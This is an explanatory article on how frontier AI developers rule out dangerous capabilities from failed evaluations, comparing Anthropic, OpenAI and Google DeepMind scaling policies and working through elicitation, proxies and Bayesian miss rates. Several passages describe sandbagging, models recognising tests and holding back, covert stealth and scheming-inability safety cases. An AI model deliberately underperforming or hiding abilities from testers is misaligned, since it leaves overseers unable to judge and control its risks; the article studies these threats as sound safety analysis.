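# Ruling Out Dangerous AI Capabilities from Failed Evaluations

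## What does it mean to rule out a dangerous capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Most of these tests concern biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before a release, and often during training, to decide how much protection a model needs. When a model does badly, the company may take this as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Ruling out a capability means concluding, with enough confidence to act on it, that a model is below the level at which the danger would begin.

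Companies set out in advance how they will respond to evaluation results in a scaling policy, a published set of rules linking what their models can do to the safeguards they need. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind.

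Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until it has safeguards that reduce the risk enough. Some safeguards stop users from getting at the ability, through refusals, filters and monitoring. Others stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A threshold describes what people could do in the world with the model's help, so someone has to judge from test scores whether a model has reached it.

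### How a test stands in for the danger

Suppose a developer fears that its new model could guide an untrained burglar through opening a bank vault, and lists that ability as a threshold in its scaling policy. The developer cannot test this by having burglars break into a real bank, but it can use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks tested in place of the dangerous one. For example, it can give the model a written exam on lock mechanisms, or ask volunteers to open a practice safe while the model advises them.

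Real evaluations face the same obstacle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with an AI's help. A tester can instead see whether the model helps that amateur on a multiple-choice exam about making a pathogen. Other proxies come closer to the real activity. A model may work as an agent, using software tools to attack a practice computer network. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Even the closest proxy leaves something out, since safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges testers to disclose this limit along with their scores.

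Before the exam, the tester has to get the model to perform at its best, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. This is called elicitation. The vault model might do poorly from a typed description of the lock and far better with photographs of the dial and an hour to reason. Developers also train their released models to refuse harmful requests, so they often test a helpful-only model, a version that answers requests the released one would refuse. For Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, Anthropic tested several versions saved at different points in training, some of them helpful-only. Different versions were strong in different fields, and Anthropic considered all their scores in its assessment, often reporting the highest.

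Before testing, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that it will treat as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. In the vault case, this might be 80% on the written exam. Neither a higher nor a lower score is conclusive. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reads the results together with other evidence and can ask for slower and costlier work, such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study. Some testers also prefer to score progress by milestones, which distinguishes a model that completes four of the five steps to opening the safe from one that completes none.

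Waiting until the model can open the practice safe without a mistake would be unwise, so our developer might raise the alarm once it can open a household padlock. The safety buffer is the distance between the level at which a test raises an alarm and the capability threshold. Developers want a buffer because they test at intervals, and a model can gain ability between tests as people find better ways of using it. The buffer works only if models learn to open padlocks well before they learn to open vaults, and this assumption about how abilities develop may be false.

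### Why a pass proves more than a failure

If the model successfully guides a volunteer through opening the practice safe, we know it can help someone open that safe, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't. This asymmetry is the main theme of *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that success on a task establishes a lower bound on the model's capabilities, but failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because better tools, more training or a new way of using the model could bring success on the same task later.

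A pass needs some checking too. The model may have memorised the solution from its training data, or guessed luckily, and a practice safe is still not a bank vault. But the tester who suspects memorisation has a record of the successful run and can look for signs of it, such as long verbatim quotation from a published answer. With a failure there is only the absence of a success, and at least five quite different things could have produced it:

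- The model lacks the ability. It does not understand how the lock works, and no amount of help would get it to the end.
- The tester prompted or equipped it badly. Nobody supplied the photographs, or the model handed in its first answer unchecked with most of its time left.
- The model refused. It took the exam for a burglary and declined to help. A small amount of further training would probably remove the refusal, so it is poor evidence about what the model could do for someone who had stolen a copy.
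- The test was broken. The practice safe had jammed. In software the equivalents are a scoring program that marks right answers wrong, a run that crashes, or a bug that cuts off the instructions before the model sees them.
- The model underperformed on purpose. It recognised the exam and gave wrong answers that it knew to be wrong. Deliberate underperformance on an evaluation is called sandbagging.

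Only the first of these is a reason to think the vault is safe. No tester observes it directly, so testers usually try to eliminate the others. METR (2024) describes a procedure for this in its guidelines on elicitation. Testers read the records of failed runs and sort the failures by cause. Refusals, formatting errors and bugs are "spurious" failures, which testers must either fix and rerun or count as successes. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, are "real", and testers may count them as failures if an honest effort to fix them on practice tasks has not worked. Some failures fall between the two groups because a fix that helps on one task would hurt performance on another.

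The sorting is less clean than the labels suggest, because METR's "real" failures include those that could be fixed with better tools that would take a lot of work to build. A determined attacker might build them. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

A poor scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, can make the model seem much less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When a later project, Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

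Barnett and Thiergart write that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. They make one concession that matters in practice. Where the worry is misuse by people, the developer does not need to know everything the model could ever do, only that no one misusing the model will get more out of it than the developer's own testers did. Testers could in principle meet this standard, since they have helpful-only versions and can train the model further, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers were meeting it in 2024. The concession does not apply where the worry is a model acting on its own, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

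How far a model falls below the threshold also matters. In an inability argument, a developer argues that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety Cases (2024)*, a paper on how developers might justify the safety of their systems, rates such arguments as potentially strong if the developer shows a large margin. Its example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though even there the paper finds it hard to rule out every later improvement in how people use the model. If the vault model cannot tell a dial from a hinge, bad prompting would have to be hiding a great deal of skill for the model to be dangerous. A large margin helps less against sandbagging than against poor equipment, because a model that fails on purpose can fail by any margin. Very low scores can also be a warning. METR treats failure on relatively easy tasks as a possible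 sign of bad elicitation, so if a model can repair an engine but not open a padlock, the tester should suspect a problem with the test.

How strongly a failed evaluation suggests that a capability is absent depends on what the tester did to rule out other explanations for the failure, and published evaluations have often done little of this. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* finds that current practice readily shows what a model can do but rarely offers statistically rigorous evidence of what it cannot do.

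### Why developers want the negative conclusion

Ruling out a dangerous capability can allow a company to release a model without adding protections. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend "no further action" when the automated tests stay under their indicative thresholds. If the vault developer gets similar results, it can start selling its model that week with the protections already in place.

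After the opposite finding, the developer has to build filters, test them against people trying to get round them, and tighten its security, perhaps while a competitor releases something similar. Under OpenAI's policy, reaching the higher threshold, "Critical", means halting further development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Safeguards also affect customers, because filters will sometimes block legitimate users. In Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) acknowledged that the safeguards might slow innovation and make capabilities less widely available.

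A developer can wrongly rule out a capability even when acting in good faith. Elicitation takes skilled people and time, and a developer that does less of it is more likely to get the result it hoped for. METR's guidelines also describe deliberate gaming, in which a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. Partly for that reason, METR wants evaluators to actively try to draw the ability out, and it treats a marked drop in the score after testers have discarded or repeated runs as evidence of gaming. A mistaken negative is also hard to correct once the weights have been published or stolen, because the developer cannot add the missing safeguards to the copies.

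### From models that failed to models that pass

Anthropic (2023) published the first scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month in which sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. At that time it was easy to conclude that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. Dragan and her colleagues described the risks in Google DeepMind's framework as "beyond the reach of present-day models", and in April 2025 OpenAI still wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. But the tests were already becoming less useful for ruling out danger. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, was released in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, OpenAI's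 o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current cyber evaluations, meaning that scores were too high for the tests to track progress or rule anything out, and that for its thresholds in AI research and weapons "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". That August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic judged the model to be over its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons and under the second, a judgement it held "with some uncertainty".

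## What must a developer show to call a model below a threshold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have rules for reaching a negative finding, meaning a decision that a model is below a capability threshold. All three have rewritten these rules since 2023, so readers need to check which version they are reading. Anthropic last updated its public list of versions on December 2, 2026. Its current version, 3.4, has been in effect since July 8. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its rules on April 17, 2026, and has promised to review them at least once a year.

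Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, still appears to be the latest. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it linked to the April 2025 announcement for the rules it had applied. In that announcement, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

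### Anthropic's affirmative case

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and matched each with a set of protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. It used fixed tests to decide whether a model had reached a level. Anthropic dropped these tests in version 2.0, in October 2024. Its changelog, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that predefined tests might miss new risks or might indicate danger well before a model was dangerous, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

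From then until February 2026, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case, a written argument that the model was far enough below the threshold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if its results on automated tests had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) would improve them. It also qualified if six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated since the last full assessment. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much they added. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, asked for it. Without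 further testing, Anthropic was in effect applying an earlier model's negative finding to the new one.

Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment of any notably more capable model and hoped to finish the assessment within about a month. The company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, now or in the coming months, barring surprising advances in the methods a moderately resourced group could use to improve it after training. Anthropic wanted to account for the possibility that someone would steal the model after testing or modify it through the company's fine-tuning products, though it admitted that these effects were very hard to estimate.

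The argument started with threat models, which describe who might cause harm, how, and which missing abilities currently prevent them. Anthropic had to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and most serious threats and had left no substantial risk untested. A test can only rule out the route to harm that it covers. The vault model from the previous section could do badly on dial locks and still get in by persuading a guard to open the door.

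Next, the tests had to provide "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". Anthropic had to explain why the tests gave the results they did, and check during testing that those results reflected the model's ability and not a flaw in the test. It also had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. The researchers were to assume that attackers might bypass refusals or steal the weights, so they tested versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. At minimum, the model needed basic fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Finally, staff had to make an informal forecast of how much scores would rise before the next full round of testing as a result of better elicitation and further training.

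These requirements deal with most of the innocent explanations for a failed test, namely poor equipment, refusals and broken tests, but not with the possibility that the model failed on purpose.

Staff set out in a Capability Report the case that a model was below the threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case succeeded. If it did, the existing protections stayed the same, although the officer could limit further training for a model just below the threshold. If it failed, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed the threshold. It would adopt the next set of protections, ASL-3, and test again to confirm that the model did not need the set above that. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" in which it would add protections because it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though a model was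 not demonstrably close to a threshold.

That default was the most demanding part of the policy. An unclear result counted against the developer, which gave Anthropic a reason to run better tests, because weak ones would leave it paying for protections it might not need. However, the default applied only if the company itself judged that its case had failed, and the two people who made that judgement also decided whether to release the model.

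### Risk Reports in place of a required showing

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, largely because it no longer wanted to commit itself to measures that its competitors might not take. Version 3.4 still has capability thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in positions of trust, and automated research. Cyberattacks were on a list of abilities to watch in version 2.2, but they have no threshold of their own in version 3.4.

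Anthropic now lists beside each threshold what it plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it recommends for the whole industry. The requirement that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety is in the industry column, and Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It also says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

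Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of a required demonstration that a model is below a threshold. The report covers all its public models and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, Anthropic describes the evidence on what its models can do, the protections in place and the remaining risk. It also discusses whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and explains whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. Anthropic separately analyses any new public model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For comparable internal models, it allows itself 30 days to do this after it recognises the added risk.

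A negative finding is therefore now one part of a broader argument. This has some merit, because a developer can say little under a policy built entirely on thresholds about a model that is probably below one, while in a Risk Report it can describe the doubt and explain what it has done about it. The format suits Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1, which it placed under the second weapons threshold "with some uncertainty". Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have faced a harder question with the same doubt, because it would have had to decide whether the case was strong enough to avoid the next set of protections.

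Version 3.4 has no equivalent default, and Anthropic does not state how it will treat a model when it is unclear whether the model is below a threshold. This matters less for known chemical and biological weapons, where the company has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections in any case. Version 3.4 also omits the earlier detailed rules on elicitation. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and gives capability evaluations as an example. It no longer commits to matching realistic attackers or to testing versions without safety training, though it may well continue to do both.

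For sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic recommends that developers start with a simple case, which may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, they should add other support, such as monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of the later stage. In it, Anthropic judges that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It also acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

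### OpenAI's automated tests and expert reviews

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Version 2 dropped the two lower grades because OpenAI had not used them in running the framework. A negative finding now usually means only that a model has not reached High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model within the framework's scope. It calls these scalable evaluations because it needs to repeat them for frequent releases. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through obtaining and growing the material to releasing it, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision, meaning few false alarms, and high recall, meaning few missed dangers. Recall is the one that matters for ruling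 out a capability. OpenAI gives no target figure for either measure.

OpenAI staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". This is slower work by experts, which can include assessments by outside evaluators, and is partly meant to check the quality of the automated tests. The group can also clear a model on low automated scores alone, without a deep dive.

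The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, without the group's participation if necessary. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI sets a more specific standard for elicitation than Anthropic now does. Its evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, and the best scaffolds then available. How far they go depends on the access OpenAI expects outsiders to have. For example, they should fine-tune the model if OpenAI intends to release the weights. This leaves a gap when OpenAI intends to keep the weights private, because someone who stole them could also fine-tune the model. In version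 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic told testers to assume that theft was possible.

OpenAI also accepts Barnett and Thiergart's central point. It regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. But OpenAI may still clear a model because it scored below a cutoff, which treats the score as evidence about the ceiling. The two positions are consistent only if OpenAI sets the cutoff low enough to leave room for later improvements. OpenAI writes that it takes the uncertainty into account and will reassess its tests as techniques improve, but it does not explain how large an allowance it makes.

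OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a research category, which means it is studying the area without a formal threshold. It says it could respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or by using a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored had it tried. Such an estimate would be valuable, but no one knows how to calculate it.

The framework applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. That includes every frontier model it plans to release, major agents it uses only internally, and older models when the terms of access change, for instance to let customers fine-tune them. Smaller updates count if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it has judged below High ordinarily needs no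 extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

Developers can also use failed tests after a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI must then argue that the model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative, and one claim it may rely on is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". It would support this claim with evaluations showing that the model cannot carry out a long series of actions without human direction. These failures are ambiguous for the same reasons as failures before the threshold, and by then the model is already known to be dangerous in some other respect.

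A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI specifies no level of assurance for its safeguards and that the framework contains very little about the evaluations themselves, which readers have to look up in system cards. The second objection is slightly overstated, because the framework has passages on elicitation and deep dives. But it gives no test names, pass marks or sample sizes, so nobody could use it to check a particular negative finding.

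### Google DeepMind's assessment and when it must be repeated

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so in one of those ways. In version 3.1 of its framework, it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are set at a lower level of ability and cover less extreme but still significant risks. A model gets a clean result only if it is below both kinds of level.

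Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company carries out a critical capability assessment. The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", with thresholds that should trigger an alert before the model reaches a critical level. Staff also consider outside evaluations and evidence from models already in use. Low-risk releases, such as sharing a model with a few trusted testers, are exempt if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable through its governance process.

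A later version of the model needs a new assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google DeepMind believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To check for new capabilities or better performance, staff review each version at the end of a post-training run, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from its main body of data. They look at the version's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations.

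The second condition gives the company considerable discretion. If a model was far below every level, repeating the whole assessment after a moderate improvement would waste effort. But that judgement depends on the original margin, so an error in the first assessment can carry over to later versions. General benchmarks may also miss a gain in one narrow and dangerous skill. Anthropic's old six-month trigger was cruder but did not depend on anyone noticing a change.

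Google DeepMind writes that it tries to use "appropriate" scaffolding, computing time and other aids to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. It does not mention testing a helpful-only version when describing the assessment. It acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than its own testers do, and concludes that evaluations should err on the side of caution. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect others to try much harder than it does.

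The company's rule on negative findings is the most explicit of the three. It treats a model below every level as an acceptable risk, and the stated reason is that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms in question. The company requires no further argument for such a model, but it has to write a safety case before releasing one that has reached a critical level. It does not name the people who make the negative finding and refers only to an internal governance structure with legal, compliance and safety reviews.

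### The policies side by side

Anthropic's version 2.2 is no longer in force, but the table includes it because it gives the most detailed account of what should support a negative finding.

| | Anthropic 2.2 (replaced) | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI version 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to be shown | The model is unlikely to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible methods | Anthropic's belief about whether it has crossed a threshold, as part of a wider argument about risk | The model has not reached High or Critical | The model has reached no Critical or Tracked Capability Level |
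| Standard of proof | "Compelling case" on threat models, "strong evidence" from tests | None stated for a negative finding | "Holistic judgment" of all the evidence | The assessment "indicates" that the model has reached no level |
| Elicitation required | Match realistic attackers; remove safety training; fine-tune at least for basic skills | No specific rule | Approximate what the expected adversary could extract; top settings, negligible refusals, best available scaffolds | "Appropriate" scaffolding, computing time and other aids |
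| Timing | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements | Risk Report every three to six months; separate analysis for significantly more capable models | Before any release that could plausibly reach a threshold not yet covered by safeguards | Before a new frontier model's first external release; again after a material change that could undermine the earlier reasoning |
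| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with board and trustee approval in some cases | Chief executive or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Internal governance bodies, with no post named |
| What follows from a negative finding | Existing protections stay | Nothing automatic; it feeds into a judgement of risks against benefits | The group may recommend no further action | Google DeepMind treats the risk as acceptable |

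### How sure must the developer be?

None of the three companies sets a maximum acceptable probability that a model it has cleared is over the threshold, or a maximum rate at which its tests may miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic's old wording, "compelling case", came closest to a standard, but whether a case is compelling depends on who is reading it.

Developers have reasons for this reticence. When Anthropic dropped fixed tests in 2024, it explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict exactly how far a model should stay from a threshold. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A developer that promised 95% confidence would need a way to calculate it, and nobody has one for most of these threats. Still, a developer could say more than these three do, by stating how large an effect its study could detect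 or by committing to publish the chance that a test of a given size would miss a real ability. Without such information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company held this year's model to the same standard as last year's.

The vague wording matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the vault model scores 75% on the written exam, just under the 80% its developer had chosen as a warning sign. In a study, six of twenty volunteers open the practice safe with the model's help, compared with three of twenty without it. The difference could be due to chance.

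Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the developer would have had trouble calling this result strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, and would have had to add protections if it could not make that case. Under version 3.4, it would describe the result in its next Risk Report and weigh it against the benefits of going ahead. OpenAI's advisory group could have cleared the model on the exam score alone, without the study. If the group had asked for the study, it would have had to make a holistic judgement, and OpenAI does not say how to decide when the evidence is balanced.

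Google DeepMind's rules don't cover the vault result, which doesn't indicate whether the model has reached a critical level. One rule applies when an assessment indicates that a model has reached no such level, and others apply when it indicates that the model has reached one. If the score had triggered an alert threshold, staff would have looked more closely at how near the model was to the critical level, but they would still have had to decide whether the model had reached it.

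The same document contains one exception. Google DeepMind defines its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness as the point at which, absent additional mitigations, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Uncertainty is therefore enough to put a model at this level, much as it was under Anthropic's old default. Google DeepMind did not word its levels for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research this way.

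## When is a failed test evidence that a capability is absent?

A developer that clears a model because it failed a test is relying on an argument, even if nobody has written it down. The argument has five premises:

1. Coverage: the tests include every route by which the model could cause the harm.
2. Necessity: a model that could do the real task could also do the proxy task.
3. Elicitation: the testers got as much out of the model as anyone who matters could.
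4. Effort: the model tried.
5. Durability: the result will still hold after release.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. Suppose the vault model could guide a burglar into a vault. It would use a route that the tests include, so it could also open the practice safe. With good elicitation and honest effort, it would have opened the safe during testing. It did not, so it cannot guide the burglar, and if the result is durable, it will not be able to next month either. If even one premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but the failed test does not show that it is.

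### How each premise can break

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists coverage, necessity and elicitation among the assumptions that developers should state openly and defend. Coverage is hard because the developer has to think of every route an attacker would find. Barnett and Thiergart believe developers might manage this for misuse with help from outside experts, though less easily if the attacker is a well-funded state. They are more doubtful about a model acting on its own, which might notice routes that no person has considered.

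The real task may not require the skill that a proxy tests, even when the two tasks look much alike. The vault model, for example, knows little about locks but can talk a guard into opening the door. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, in which developers test the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, in which they show that a model lacks some skill they assume the action requires. If that assumption is wrong, the indirect argument fails even if the tests were done well.

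In 2025, Google DeepMind claimed that a model could cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals only if it had both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It concluded from failed tests that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked at least one of these. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of severe harm that had not required such stealth. The cases they found include a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital that led to losses of more than $460 million in August 2012.

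Both cases were accidents, so they do not show that an AI could cause such harm on purpose. But they weaken Google DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers also found no case studies or formal threat modelling supporting it.

Poor elicitation can make a model score well below what it can do, and the next section covers how far below. Faulty tasks also lower scores. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes. When METR left out seven tasks it had identified as problematic, the estimate rose to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

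If a model is not trying, more testing of the same kind may not help. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a tester who sees only behaviour cannot detect when a model is exactly imitating a weaker one. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) avoids the problem by using safeguards that work however capable the model is.

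A failed test can stop being good evidence that a capability is absent if users build better tools, the developer adds features or a thief takes the weights. Developers also extend results to models they have not yet tested. According to Barrett and colleagues, when Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumed that any model it developed before the next round of testing would also be below the critical level. They also point out that customers want models that understand the situation they are in, so the company is working to create an ability that its safety argument assumes is absent.

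Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions behind forecasts of this kind. One is that warning signs come first, which safety buffers also assume. Another is that developers track everything that improves a model, including data and algorithms as well as computing power. They argue that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions rigorously.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take little effort and would help outsiders see where a negative finding is weakest. The halting rule is far more drastic, because Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions have no good justification today, and a regulator who agreed would have to stop the most advanced AI development at once.

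### How far a failure shifts the odds

No developer can be certain of all five premises, so a failed test can only lower the probability that a model is over the threshold. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

P(over | fail) = P(over) × P(fail | over) ÷ [P(over) × P(fail | over) + P(below) × P(fail | below)]

Here P(over) is the probability, before the test, that the model is over the threshold (the prior). P(fail | over) is the probability that a model over the threshold fails the test (the miss rate).

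Suppose the developer of the vault model starts with a 30% prior that the model is over the threshold, and believes that 95% of models below the threshold would fail its exam. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be over the threshold and 700 below it. If the exam has a 10% miss rate, 30 of the models over the threshold fail, along with 665 of those below it. So 695 models fail, and 30 of them, or about 4%, are over the threshold. If the miss rate is 40%, 785 models fail, and 120 of them, or about 15%, are over the threshold.

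Even a small chance of each premise failing can add up to miss rates like these. Suppose that, for a model over the threshold, each of the five premises independently has a 98% chance of holding. All five then hold about 90% of the time, so the exam could miss about 10% of dangerous models. If each has a 90% chance, all five hold only 59% of the time, and the exam could miss about 41%.

The prior matters as much as the test. The table shows the probability that a model is above the threshold after it fails the test, again assuming that 95% of models below the threshold fail.

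| Prior | Test misses 10% | Test misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 30% | 4% | 15% |
| 60% | 14% | 39% |

As models improve in general, a new model is more likely, before any testing, to exceed a given capability threshold. Failing the same test in the same way may therefore be much less reassuring for a 2026 model than it was for a 2023 model.

A second test helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first test's. Suppose the developer follows the exam, which misses 40% of dangerous models, with a practical test that also misses 40%. If the errors are independent, the practical test catches 72 of the 120 dangerous models that the exam missed, and the probability that a model failing both tests is dangerous falls from 15% to about 7%. If the errors are fully shared, the same models fail both tests and the probability stays at 15%. This could happen if both tests used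 the same bad scaffold, or if the model recognised both as tests and held back. If the practical test misses 70% of the dangerous models that the exam missed, the probability falls to about 12%. Adding a different kind of test is therefore better than making the exam longer.

Barrett and colleagues tried to weigh Google DeepMind's evidence on Gemini in this way, by asking whether the results were more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They declined to publish numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks. Because those tasks are a proxy for real use, they found only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two judgements on situational awareness.

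### Why nobody knows the miss rate

A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects, so a test with a 10% miss rate has a sensitivity of 90%. Medical researchers can estimate the sensitivity of a new test for a disease by giving it to patients already known to have the disease, perhaps from a biopsy. AI developers can't do this for a dangerous capability that no model has yet shown, because they have no model known to have it. The 10% and 40% in the example are made up, and a real developer would also have to guess these figures.

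There are partial substitutes. The vault developer could give its exam to working locksmiths, whose failure would show that the exam was broken or too hard. But a model's skills differ from a person's, so a model that could open the vault might still fail an exam that every locksmith passes. The developer could also train a model to hide a skill and check whether testers find it, though hidden skills that arise naturally may behave differently. Or it could wait for someone to find better methods and then check what the old test missed, as happened when Project Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo a better scaffold. That comparison gives only a lower bound on what the old test missed, and it comes too late to inform the original decision.

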